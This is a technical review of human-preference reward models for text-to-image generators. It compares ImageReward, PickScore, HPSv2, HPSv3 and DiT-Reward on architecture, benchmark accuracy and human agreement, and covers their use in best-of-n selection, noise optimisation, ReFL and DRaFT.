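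The wider spread raises the loss for the label A from 0.05 to 0.22. It therefore lowers the average loss only if more than about one label in ten goes against the prediction. Training should widen the spread for kinds of images that are often labelled inconsistently, and narrow it elsewhere.

A Bradley-Terry scorer can express doubt by placing two scores close together, so Ma and colleagues are not quite right to say that older losses give every prediction equal confidence. But that is its only way to express doubt, and it isn't always enough. Suppose people prefer A to B 95% of the time and C to B 81% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. No three fixed scores fit those numbers, because A would have to be 3 points above B and C about 1.5 points above B, while A and C would have to be equal. If each score instead has a mean and a spread, A and C can both have a mean 3 points above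 B's, and C can have a spread of 3.

### Limits on image size and prompt length

A scorer can't learn from a difference between images if shrinking them removes it. HPSv2 shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels, while many current generators produce images of 1,024 × 1,024. A finger 12 pixels wide in one of those images shrinks to less than 3 pixels, so a sixth finger may be hard to make out. The version of CLIP behind PickScore and HPSv2 then divides the smaller image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, each covering 64 × 64 pixels of the original.

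Ma and colleagues resized HPSv3's training images to about 448 × 448 pixels, four times as many pixels as 224 × 224. At that size, the finger would be about 5 pixels wide. This is still a large reduction, and it can easily lose small print or a distant face.

Low input resolution affects training as well as use. If a person rejected an image because of a malformed hand, and the hand is a blur at 224 pixels, the scorer's input doesn't show the reason for the label. The label then either acts as noise or teaches the scorer to associate the rejection with some other difference between the two images.

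CLIP's text encoder also limits prompts to 77 tokens, including two that mark the start and end. The sample code in PaddleNLP's *PickScore_v1*, a copy of the scorer's model card, cuts off anything beyond that. This was rarely a problem with short prompts, but many of HPDv3's machine-written descriptions of photographs are long. One describes a peacock's posture, blue body and crest before it gets to the blue, green and gold patterns on the tail feathers. A CLIP-based scorer would lose the text from about the fourth sentence on, so the wrong tail colours would not lower an image's score. Qwen2-VL accepts much longer text.

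### Backbone, data or loss?

Ablations, which change one part of a system and keep the rest, help show which choices matter. When Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on different numbers of prompts, its accuracy was 63.07% with 1,000 prompts, 63.18% with 2,000, 64.71% with 4,000 and 65.14% with 8,000. Eight times as much data added about two points. The increases are uneven, but with 6,399 test pairs each figure has a sampling error of at least 0.6 points, so only the overall rise is informative.

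Xu and colleagues also put a similar head on CLIP and trained it in a similar way. It reached 61.87% with 4,000 prompts and 62.98% with 8,000, so BLIP with 1,000 prompts did about as well as CLIP with 8,000. They suggest this may be because BLIP's developers had cleaned its pretraining data, or because BLIP's text encoder takes in the image while CLIP's processes only text. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

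Ma and colleagues compared backbones on four test sets. The figures are preference accuracy in percent:

| Backbone | Loss | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | Not stated | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Mean and spread | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Bradley-Terry | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Mean and spread | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

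On HPDv3, the 7B model beats CLIP by 13.4 points, and the new loss adds only 0.6. Moving to a vision-language model isn't enough by itself, though, and size seems to matter a lot. Qwen2-VL-2B is also a vision-language model, but it is worse than CLIP on three of the four sets.

The CLIP result is also suspiciously low. The model was trained with comparisons newly collected for HPDv3, so it should have beaten PickScore and HPSv2, two CLIP-based models that predate those comparisons. It scored 63.5% on the HPDv3 test set, while they scored 65.6% and 65.3%. Ma and colleagues trained all the backbones under identical conditions, and settings that suit a 7B model may suit CLIP badly. CLIP's shorter text limit would also hurt it on HPDv3's long prompts. The 13.4-point gap therefore probably overstates how much better the larger model's features are.

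The versions of HPSv3 that Ma and colleagues trained on one older dataset each point to the data instead. This table sets their accuracy beside that of the original scorers:

| Training data and test set | Original scorer | HPSv3's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | HPSv2 (CLIP): 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore (CLIP): 70.5% | 70.6% |
| ImageReward's data | ImageReward (BLIP): 65.1% | 65.5% |

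With the same source of data, a much larger and newer backbone made almost no difference to accuracy. The comparison is imperfect, because HPSv2's figure benefits from tuning on its test set and accuracy can't rise far on sets where people disagree. Even so, the result suggests that CLIP and BLIP were not the main limit on the older scorers.

These three versions scored only 63.4% to 66.6% on the HPDv3 test set, against 76.9% for the version with the full training mix. In the one run that Ma and colleagues report, neither the 7B backbone without the new data nor CLIP with it gained much, and the large improvement came from combining the 7B backbone with the new data. Part of that improvement also came from the similarity between HPDv3's training and test pairs, which were collected through the same process. On ImageReward's test set, training on the full mix scored only 1.3 points higher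 than training on ImageReward's data alone.

The evidence for the mean-and-spread loss is thin. It improved results on all four test sets, but by only 0.1 points on HPD v2. The largest gain was 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, where noisy labels are likely. This would fit the motive for the loss, but Kirstain and colleagues' test set has only 500 examples and a sampling error of about two points. Ma and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Of the losses discussed here, the one Kirstain and colleagues rejected had the clearest effect. It lowered PickScore's performance by five points.

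### DiT-Reward: building a scorer from a generator

CLIP, BLIP and Qwen2-VL learned by matching images to text or describing them. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a backbone that learned to generate images. A generator needs to represent anatomy, lighting and composition to draw them, so its internal features might also help judge a finished picture.

Yang and colleagues' scorer uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a generator with about 8 billion weights. An encoder compresses the image into a latent, the smaller grid of numbers on which the generator works. The generator is designed for noisy input, so the method mixes in 0.5% noise, too little to damage the picture. The latent and the prompt then go through the generator once. The method takes the image features from four of the 38 layers, averages each set over all positions in the image, and joins the four averages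 into one vector. A small head turns this vector into a score. They trained the generator layers and the head with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, on the same mix of data as HPSv3.

| Scorer | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

DiT-Reward is ahead on every set, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and its largest lead, on Pick-a-Pic, depends on which figure one uses for HPSv3. Ma and colleagues reported 72.8%, while Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they tested the released HPSv3 with PickScore's official procedure. That procedure gives half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie, so different handling of ties might explain some of the difference, but neither paper confirms this. If the 72.8% figure is right, DiT-Reward is well behind on that set. The safest conclusion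 is that a generator's features are about as good as a VLM's for predicting human preferences, which is still surprising because nobody had trained the generator to judge images.

Yang and colleagues then froze the generator and trained only a head of about 10 million weights. Accuracy was 72.3% on HPDv3, 78.0% on HPD v2, 60.9% on Pick-a-Pic and 57.5% on ImageReward's set. The generator therefore already contained much of the information needed for HPDv3. HPDv3 includes images from generators of very different quality, while ImageReward's images come from Stable Diffusion, so the weak result on ImageReward's set suggests that the frozen features are better at separating good generators from bad ones than at separating similar images.

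Accuracy also depends on which layer the features come from. With features from a single layer of the frozen generator, accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 58.7% at the first layer to 72.0% at layer 24, then declined towards the end. The last layers have to produce an estimate for removing noise, which may leave less room for general information about the picture. As with Qwen2-VL, larger models did better. A fully trained scorer based on the 2.5-billion-weight version of the same generator reached 71.5% on HPDv3, compared with 77.6% for the 8-billion version.

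DiT-Reward can also score latents directly when the image generator uses the same latents. Other scorers need the finished picture, which means decoding the latent into pixels and then encoding the pixels again. When scoring latents directly, DiT-Reward took 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3, and used about the same amount of memory. For ordinary image files, it took 154 milliseconds and needed 27 gigabytes of memory instead of 16.

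When Yang and colleagues used each scorer to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, two AI judges gave higher overall marks to the version trained with DiT-Reward. GPT-5 gave it an average of 7.41 out of 10, against 7.18 for the version trained with HPSv3, and Gemini-3-Flash gave 7.02 against 6.61. The HPSv3 version scored about 0.1 higher on prompt adherence. Yang and colleagues suggest that a VLM is better at following text, while a generator is better at capturing structure. DiT-Reward also takes its features only from the image side of the network, and they propose adding features from the text side.

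*HPSv3++*, from the same month, keeps a VLM backbone and aims to correct HPSv3's misjudgements of newer generators. It adds a component that estimates the generator's capability from the image, and an input for how far the generator has progressed in its own training against a reward. The network uses both to rescale and shift its features before the head computes the score. The same image and prompt can therefore get different scores at different stages of the generator's training.

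## How often do the scores agree with people?

Researchers usually test a scorer by its preference accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the higher score to the image people chose. Random guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is harder to determine because people often disagree about which of two images is better, and when two people make opposite choices, no scorer can agree with both.

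### How often people agree with each other

Xu and colleagues measured how often they and ImageReward's paid annotators chose the same image from each of 778 pairs. Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of the pairs, as did an annotator and a researcher, while two researchers agreed on 71.2%. Everyone worked from the same guidelines, so much of the disagreement probably came from differences in taste or from images that were about equally good. The ImageReward model matched individual annotators on 65.3% of the pairs, as often as they matched each other.

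Agreement was higher on the test set of HPD v2, where ten people ranked every group of images and Wu and colleagues found that two of them agreed on 78.1% of pairs. The images probably explain much of the difference. HPD v2's test images come from nine generators of very uneven quality, plus some photographs, while ImageReward's data contains only Stable Diffusion images. When one image came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the other from CogView2, a generator of similar quality, people agreed 62.1% of the time. When the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, they agreed 93.1% of the time. Agreement therefore depends on the pairs as much as on the people, so the rate on one test set is a poor guide to the rate on another.

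A scorer can agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 78% of people prefer image A to image B. Two people chosen at random agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of the time. A scorer that gives A the higher score agrees with 78% of people. If every pair in ImageReward's data were split like this, the best possible accuracy against one person's labels would be about 78%. If people were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it would equal the rate at which people agree with each other, 65.3%, so the real limit is somewhere between the two.

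The same reasoning gives a range for how often one person should match the majority. For HPD v2 the range is 78% to 87%, and Wu and colleagues report that a single person agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. For ImageReward's data the range is again 65% to 78%, but Xu and colleagues report that an annotator matched the annotators' majority choice on only 53.9% of pairs, while researchers matched it on 73.4%. The annotators' figure is odd, because an annotator should not agree less with the majority than with the individuals who form it. Counting tied votes as disagreements could make it this low, but Xu and colleagues don't explain it.

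Wu and colleagues reprint the 53.9% as a human baseline. This makes ImageReward's 65.1% accuracy look far better than a person's, so the baseline is best ignored.

### Accuracy across test sets

Ma and colleagues report the accuracy of the main scorers on four sets of human choices, and *HPSv3++* gives results for its own scorer on three of them. The figures are percentages:

| Scorer | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
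|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| HPS (2023) | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| PickScore (2023) | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS (2024) | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
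| HPSv3++ (2026) | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | 86.7 |

On ImageReward's test set, accuracy has hardly changed since 2023. ImageReward scored 65.1%, and HPSv3, a much larger model trained on over ten times as many pairs, scored 66.8%. MPS has the highest score in the column, 67.5%. A scorer that Su and colleagues presented in November 2026 reached 66.3%. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so most of these differences are too small to mean much.

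All of these scores are close to 65.3%, the rate at which two annotators agreed. The limit could be as high as 78%, so the scorers may not have reached it. It might be even higher, because Xu and colleagues took the test labels from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than others did, and those labels may be more consistent than the ones behind the 65.3%. But larger backbones and more data have so far brought little improvement on this set.

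The HPD v2 column needs a different human baseline. Wu and colleagues list HPSv2's accuracy for each pair of image sources, and those figures are consistent with a test of 15,300 pairs, each with a single label combined from the ten people's rankings. The overall score of 83.3% therefore measures agreement with a group. Wu and colleagues compare it with the 78.1% agreement between two individuals, and conclude that a scorer trained on many people's choices can be more accurate than one person. The fairer comparison is with the 85.0% that a single person scored against the averaged ranking, which they also report. HPSv2 falls below that figure, and HPSv3, at 85.4%, is about level with it. HPSv3 could in principle score much higher, because averaging ten rankings removes much of the noise in individual choices.

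The LAION aesthetic predictor also does best on HPD v2, where it reaches 76.8% without seeing the prompt, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward. Looks alone must therefore be enough to predict many of the choices. This fits with the instruction telling workers to put an attractive, undistorted image ahead of a more faithful one, and with the large gaps in quality between the generators.

Every older scorer does much worse on HPDv3. PickScore falls from 79.8% on HPD v2 to 65.6%, HPSv2 from 83.3% to 65.3%, and MPS from 83.5% to 64.3%. CLIP does no better than guessing. HPDv3 contains images from newer generators, which the older scorers were not trained on, and many long prompts that CLIP-based scorers have to cut off.

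Human disagreement is unlikely to explain the scorers' errors on HPDv3. Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset, and if it also applied to the test pairs, people mostly agreed about them. In that case, a scorer with 65% accuracy is wrong on about a third of pairs that people found fairly easy. On ImageReward's test set, a scorer with the same accuracy agrees with an annotator about as often as another annotator would.

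HPSv3++ raised accuracy on HPDv3 by almost ten points. Nearly all of the increase came in its second training stage, which added the component that estimates a generator's capability from the image. HPDv3's pairs compare different generators, so part of the increase may come from giving higher scores to images that look like a better generator's work. That can't explain all of it, because the same stage also improved accuracy on pairs in which Qwen-Image made both images, from 74.7% to 79.1% for looks and from 79.8% to 88.1% for prompt adherence.

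The same scorer can agree with people much more often on some tests than on others. HPSv3++ scores 66.0% on ImageReward's set and 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, where HPSv3 scored 70.8%. On MJ-Bench, HPSv3++ scores 69.8% on pairs that test prompt adherence and 98.7% on pairs that test image quality.

### Why scorers do best on their own data

PickScore beats every other scorer of 2023 and 2024 on Pick-a-Pic, by at least 3.8 points, but it is worse than HPSv2 on ImageReward's set and on HPD v2. Differences in architecture could explain some of this, so the best evidence comes from the versions of HPSv3 that Ma and colleagues trained on one older dataset each:

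| Trained on | Tested on ImageReward | Tested on Pick-a-Pic | Tested on HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's data | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 |
| HPD v2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 |

Training a reward model on data from the same dataset as the test set raises its agreement with people by about 2 points on HPD v2, 3 to 4.5 points on ImageReward's set, and 6 points on Pick-a-Pic.

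Part of the advantage comes from the labelling rules. ImageReward's harmlessness rule penalises violent images that a Pick-a-Pic user might have asked for and chosen. The same pair of images could therefore have opposite labels in the two datasets, and no scorer could match both.

Agreement also depends on who labelled the images and which images they labelled. One team of 57 workers labelled both the training and test sets of HPD v2, so a scorer trained on that dataset can gain accuracy on the test set by learning habits peculiar to the team. A scorer also learns most about the faults that were common in its training images. If distorted faces were common, it had many examples of people rejecting them, but it may have had few examples of misspelled signs, which matter more once faces are usually right.

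A scorer's accuracy on sources it wasn't trained on is therefore the most relevant figure for someone who wants to score new images. HPSv3's results include few such figures, because its training mix drew on all four sources in the table. A scorer trained on a source also doesn't always do best on it. MPS and HPSv2 both did slightly better than ImageReward on ImageReward's own test set, without training on its data.

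### Which pairs stay in the test

Accuracy also depends on which pairs the developers keep in the test set. Suppose that 95% of people prefer the same image in half of the pairs, and only 60% do in the other half. Suppose also that a scorer scores the majority's choice higher in all the clear pairs and in 60% of the close ones.

If each label comes from one random person, the scorer matches the label on 95% of the clear pairs. On the close pairs, it matches when it and the person both pick the majority's choice (0.6 × 0.6) or both pick the other image (0.4 × 0.4). That happens 52% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 73.5%. If the labels record the majority's choice instead, it scores 100% on the clear pairs and 60% on the close ones, or 80% overall. If the developers remove the close pairs, the same scorer's accuracy rises to 95% with individual labels and 100% with majority labels.

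Removing disputed pairs is reasonable if the aim is to catch clear mistakes, since neither choice is clearly wrong when people are evenly divided. But it also makes accuracy higher than it would be on ordinary images, which include close pairs.

Filtering with AI judges can have a stronger effect. For the dataset behind HPSv3++, the developers dropped a pair when two automated judges, a general VLM and HPSv3, both disagreed with the human label. This removed 29% of the pairs labelled for looks and 34% of those labelled for prompt adherence. Some of the removed labels were surely wrong, but others may have been correct where both judges erred, and a scorer that starts from HPSv3 would probably get many of those pairs wrong too.

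The test pairs come from those the developers kept, so HPSv3++'s accuracy of 88.1% on prompt adherence applies to only about two thirds of the original pairs. If it were wrong on all the dropped pairs, its accuracy against the original human labels would be 58%. The true figure is probably well above that, but we can't tell how far above without results for the dropped pairs.

### Results on Multimodal RewardBench 2

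*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, December 2025) is a harder test. It has 1,000 preference pairs for text-to-image generation, along with sets for other tasks such as image editing. The prompts come from five existing benchmarks that test things like composition, reasoning and writing text in images. The images come from generators current in 2025, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

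Hu and colleagues first removed easy pairs. Nine general-purpose VLMs compared the two images in each pair, once in each order, because VLMs often favour whichever image comes first. If at least 90% of these judgements were for the same image, the researchers dropped the pair. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale from a clear preference for one image to a clear preference for the other, without knowing which generators had made the images. The researchers also dropped pairs if the ratings were more than four points apart, the average was too close to the middle, or the vote was tied. About half of the annotated pairs remained, and on the image-generation pairs among them the annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time.

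This design leaves pairs that people find clear but that AI judges don't all find obvious. The trained scorers did badly on them. HPSv3 was right on 60.2%, PickScore on 58.6%, HPSv2 on 54.7% and ImageReward on 54.0%. UnifiedReward, a VLM trained on human preferences for several tasks, reached 59.8%. Preference training helped, since the CLIP score, which has none, was right on only 51.0%. But the best general-purpose VLM reached 74.4% without any training for this task.

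Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so HPSv3 and PickScore are too close to rank. This is surprising because HPSv3 is two years newer, has a far larger backbone and beats PickScore by 11 points on HPDv3. Much of that lead may come from how closely HPDv3's test pairs resemble its training pairs.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the scorers do badly because they learned from images made by older generators. This is plausible for PickScore and HPSv2, and the unfamiliar prompts may add to the problem. Accuracy is also lower because the researchers removed the pairs on which AI judges agreed, many of which a trained scorer would have got right. HPSv3's 60.2% is therefore not an estimate of its accuracy on typical images from new generators. The errors are still real, because the annotators rarely disagreed about these pairs.

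In 57% of the benchmark's pairs, counted across all its tasks, both images come from the same generator. Hu and colleagues don't report the trained scorers' accuracy on these pairs separately, but they do for five general VLMs, which were 5 to 12 points less accurate on them than on pairs from two generators. Images from the same generator tend to share its strengths and faults, which leaves only finer differences to judge. Best-of-n selection compares only images from the same generator, so accuracy on pairs from different generators will tend to overstate how well a scorer does at it.

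### Ranking generators

A scorer that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank generators well, because a ranking averages over many prompts. ImageReward, for example, exactly matched Xu and colleagues' order of six generators, which a random order would do only one time in 720. But some of the gaps were tiny. Openjourney averaged 0.261 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 0.246, a predicted preference of 50.4% for Openjourney, so a different set of prompts could easily have reversed them. CogView2, in last place, averaged much lower, at −1.238.

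The two rankings also used the images differently. Each generator made ten images per prompt. The researchers picked the best one and ranked the generators on those picks, while ImageReward's averages cover all the images. A generator that produces one excellent picture and nine poor ones would do well in the researchers' ranking and badly in ImageReward's.

ImageReward's lower correlation on photo captions, 0.77, may not reflect a flaw in the scorer. People ranked the generators only on the user prompts, so the human ranking may not hold for captions. ImageReward moved DALL-E 2 from third place to first on the captions, and people might have done the same.

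Ma and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 11 generators and 12,000 prompts. This table gives two measures of how closely each scorer's ranking matched the human one:

| Scorer | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| PickScore | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| HPSv2 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| HPSv3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Kendall's measure is easier to interpret. It is the share of generator pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. HPSv3's value of 0.82 means that its ranking differed from people's on which generator was better in roughly 9% of pairs. For PickScore, the figure is about 18%.

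These correlations are encouraging, but a high value is fairly easy to reach because some of the generators differ greatly in quality. HPSv3 gives Stable Diffusion 2.0 an average of −0.24 and Kolors 10.55, a difference people can see without a scorer. A developer would most want help comparing the four best generators, but their averages are within 0.3 points of each other, and HPSv2 gave three of them the same score. Ma and colleagues also don't describe how they obtained the human ranking. Many of the prompts come from the dataset used to train HPSv3, so it may have had an advantage here too.

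### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's on 55% of prompts, and a scorer makes random errors on 35% of pairs. The scorer counts a win for A in two situations: when A's image is better and the scorer is right (0.55 × 0.65), or when A's image is worse and the scorer is wrong (0.45 × 0.35). A's measured win rate is therefore

0.3575 + 0.1575 = 51.5%

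The errors shrink A's lead from 5 points to 1.5, but A is still ahead. In general, a random error rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e.

A smaller lead takes more prompts to detect. With 100 prompts, chance alone moves the win rate by about 5 points in a typical test, so this scorer would put A ahead only about 62% of the time. That rises to about 96% with 3,200 prompts, the size of HPSv2's benchmark, and to almost 100% with 12,000. The number of prompts needed is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is about 11 here, so this scorer needs about 4,400 prompts to determine the order as reliably as error-free judges would with 400.

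More prompts don't help if the scorer's errors all favour the same generator. Suppose people prefer A's image on 55% of prompts, but B's images are glossier and the scorer overrates gloss. If it wrongly picks B's image on a fifth of the prompts where people prefer A's, and makes no other mistakes, A's measured win rate is 0.55 × 0.8 = 44%, and B comes out ahead. Testing on 12,000 prompts would only make this wrong result look more certain. The scorer with random errors ranks the generators correctly despite being right on only 65% of pairs, while this one ranks them wrongly despite being right on 89%. Preference accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a ranking is reliable.

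HPSv2 may overrate images from VQGAN+CLIP, an early generator. Its accuracy was only 51.5% when it compared these images with VQ-Diffusion's, and the same when it compared them with FuseDream's. If HPSv2 simply couldn't tell the generators apart, it should have given them similar average scores. But on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, it scores VQGAN+CLIP more than a point above each of the others, which is a large gap on its scale. One possible reason is that VQGAN+CLIP adjusts a picture until CLIP finds a close match with the prompt, and HPSv2 is itself built on CLIP. FuseDream also uses CLIP in this way, however, so this can't fully explain why HPSv2 scores VQGAN+CLIP higher than FuseDream.

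Different scorers can make the same errors. On Su and colleagues' test of object positions, CLIP did no better than guessing. ImageReward chose the right description 52.0% of the time, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%, so all three were practically guessing too. HPSv3 chose correctly 85.9% of the time. If a generator often puts objects in the wrong place, the three older scorers are unlikely to give it lower scores for that, however many prompts a developer uses. Their agreement with each other would not be independent evidence that the generator is good.

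Tests aimed at one skill can expose errors like these, which don't show up in an overall accuracy figure. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test with 365 pairs of images. In each pair, one image comes from the correct prompt and the other from an altered version. People checked every pair, so the right answer doesn't depend on taste.

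## How is a score used to improve an image generator?

Developers also use scorers to get better images from a generator. One way is to generate several images and keep the highest-scoring one. Other methods search for better starting noise or change the generator's weights. These can raise the score much further, but their results depend more on the scorer's accuracy.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection only requires the generator to produce more images. Xu and colleagues tested it on prompts from DiffusionDB that came with 9, 25 or 64 images each. For every prompt, they took the three images that ImageReward and several other scorers each rated highest, and three annotators ranked these selections. On average, ImageReward's selections beat randomly chosen images 77.1% of the time, CLIP's selections 69.3% of the time and the LAION aesthetic predictor's selections 69.8% of the time.

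This was a favourable test for ImageReward, because the images came from the same database as its training images. Best-of-n may help less with a newer generator, whose images differ from ImageReward's training images.

Generating more images to choose from helps, but each fourfold increase in their number adds less than the last. Suppose scores and people's opinions both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. Keeping the top-scoring image out of 4 then raises people's average opinion by 0.51 standard deviations. The gain is 0.88 with 16 images and 1.17 with 64.

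Selection is also limited to the images the generator makes. If a generator draws the right number of cats in 5% of its images, 64 attempts will include at least one correct image 96% of the time. If it succeeds in only 0.5% of images, that falls to 27%. In both cases, the scorer still has to give a correct image the highest score.

Ma and colleagues extended selection into an iterative method called Chain-of-Human-Preference, or CoHP. It has two stages:

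1. Four generators (FLUX.1-dev, Kolors, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3) each make four images for the prompt. HPSv3 scores them, and the generator with the highest average continues alone.
2. That generator makes a batch of images. The program takes the one with the highest score, mixes noise into it, and has the generator denoise it again with the same prompt to make the next batch. After four rounds, the program keeps the highest-scoring image from any round.

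The amount of noise determines how much can change. The first two rounds use a noise strength of 0.8, which leaves little of the old picture. Later rounds use 0.5, which preserves more of the layout while the generator redraws the details.

Over 1,000 prompts, the average HPSv3 score in the second stage rose from 11.59 in the first round to 12.84 in the fourth. Most of that gain came in the second round, and a fifth round added nothing. But HPSv3 was also used to choose the images, so its scores were likely to rise whether or not people would see an improvement. When Ma and colleagues asked people to judge 100 cases, CoHP with HPSv3 beat CoHP with ImageReward 87% of the time. That is evidence for HPSv3 over ImageReward, but it doesn't show whether CoHP beats ordinary best-of-n selection with the same number of images.

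### Searching for better starting noise

Best-of-n tries starting noise at random, but a program can also search for noise that produces a high-scoring image. Because the scorer is a neural network, the program can calculate its gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would raise or lower the score. The program then uses the chain rule to work back through the generator and calculate how changes in the noise would affect the score.

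Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, used this to improve one image at a time without changing the generator's weights. Their method generates an image, scores it, and moves the noise a small distance in the direction that raises the score. It does this 50 times and keeps the best image it has found. Each update is

new noise = noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ₁ × score₁ + … + λ₄ × score₄]

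Here η is the step size, and the λs are weights for four scorers: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP. Using several scorers makes it harder to raise the total by exploiting a flaw in one of them. K keeps the noise similar to what the generator saw in training:

K(noise) = (d − 1) log‖noise‖ − ‖noise‖² / 2

where d is how many numbers the noise contains and ‖noise‖ is its length as a vector. K is largest when the length is √(d − 1), which is typical of random noise. For a 512 × 512 image from Stable Diffusion, d is 16,384 and this length is about 128. K restricts only the length, though, so the noise can still develop patterns that would rarely occur by chance.

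ReNO works on generators that produce an image in a single step. With an ordinary generator, the gradient has to pass back through dozens of steps, and each one can enlarge or shrink it. Over 50 steps, multiplying it by 1.2 each time would make it about 9,000 times too large, while multiplying it by 0.8 would leave almost nothing. An earlier method called DOODL passed the gradient back through all the steps of a 50-step generator and took 20 minutes per image. With ReNO, Eyring and colleagues needed 20 to 50 seconds, which is practical for a single picture but much slower than the fraction of a second that single-step generators normally take.

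On Amazon Mechanical Turk, people preferred images from the one-step generator SD-Turbo with ReNO to images from plain SD-Turbo 77% of the time. They also preferred them to images from SDXL, a larger generator running 50 steps, more than 60% of the time. Eyring and colleagues caution that votes from this site can be noisy.

The choice of scorer affects what improves. On a test of whether objects have the colours given in the prompt, SD-Turbo scored 0.55 without ReNO, 0.63 with PickScore alone, and 0.77 with ImageReward alone. However, ImageReward slightly lowered the aesthetic score, while PickScore and HPSv2 raised it. Using all four scorers together raised the colour score to 0.78 and the aesthetic score slightly. The colour test may exaggerate ImageReward's advantage, because it examines images with a version of BLIP, the model on which ImageReward is built. The GenEval benchmark avoids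 this problem by using an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. SD-Turbo's GenEval score rose from 0.49 to 0.62 with all four scorers.

Eyring and colleagues also noticed that very different generators had similar benchmark results after ReNO. They suggest that the scorers were now limiting the results because they capture relations between objects poorly.

### ReFL: sending the gradient into the generator

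Selection and noise optimisation have to be repeated for every picture. Training the generator takes more computation at the start, but afterwards it can produce better images in one attempt.

Xu and colleagues introduced Reward Feedback Learning, or ReFL, alongside ImageReward. For each prompt, the generator starts from random noise and denoises it as usual, without storing the information needed for gradients, until it reaches a randomly chosen late step. It then estimates the finished picture in a single step. ImageReward scores the estimate, and the gradient goes back through only that step to update the generator's weights.

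ReFL has to score the estimated image at a late denoising step because ImageReward was trained on finished pictures. Early in denoising, many different pictures are still possible and the estimate is blurry. Xu and colleagues tracked the scores of several images over 40 steps. Up to step 15, every estimate scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, the better images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore picks its step from the last ten.

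Training uses two losses:

reward loss = λ × average of φ(score of the estimated picture)

pretraining loss = average of ‖noise added − noise predicted‖²

The function φ turns a high score into a low loss, and λ is 0.001, which keeps the scorer's influence small. The pretraining loss is the usual denoising objective, calculated on real captioned pictures. Each round updates the generator once with each loss. Without the pretraining loss, the generator could quickly overfit to ImageReward and lose what it had learned about ordinary pictures.

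Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way and had people rank its images for 466 prompts from real users. The trained version beat the original 58.8% of the time. On 90 prompts designed to be difficult, it won 58.5% of the time. These human judgements are better evidence of improvement than a rise in ImageReward's own score.

The study also compared ReFL with less direct training methods that used the same scorer. One of them, RAFT, generates images, trains the generator on those with the highest scores, and repeats. The trained generator won 49.9% of comparisons with the original after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting and the limited quality of the images that the generator could make for its own training set.

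### DRaFT: how far back should the gradient go?

ReFL takes a shortcut by scoring an estimate of the finished picture. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which finishes the picture, scores it, and sends the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps.

Calculating the gradient through every step would normally take too much memory, because it requires the network's internal values from each one. DRaFT stores only the input to each step and recalculates the rest when needed. It also uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W.

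Clark and colleagues found that the gradient doesn't need to go through every step. Gradients grew very large as they passed through more steps, and using only the last step gave the best results for the computing time. Training through only the last step still changes the whole picture, including its layout, because the generator uses the same weights at every step. They made this version about twice as fast by adding a little noise to the finished image, denoising it again, and including the gradients from these extra examples.

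Their finding conflicts with Xu and colleagues' report that training on only the last step was unstable and gave bad results. LoRA may explain the difference, because it limits how much the generator can change, but this is a guess.

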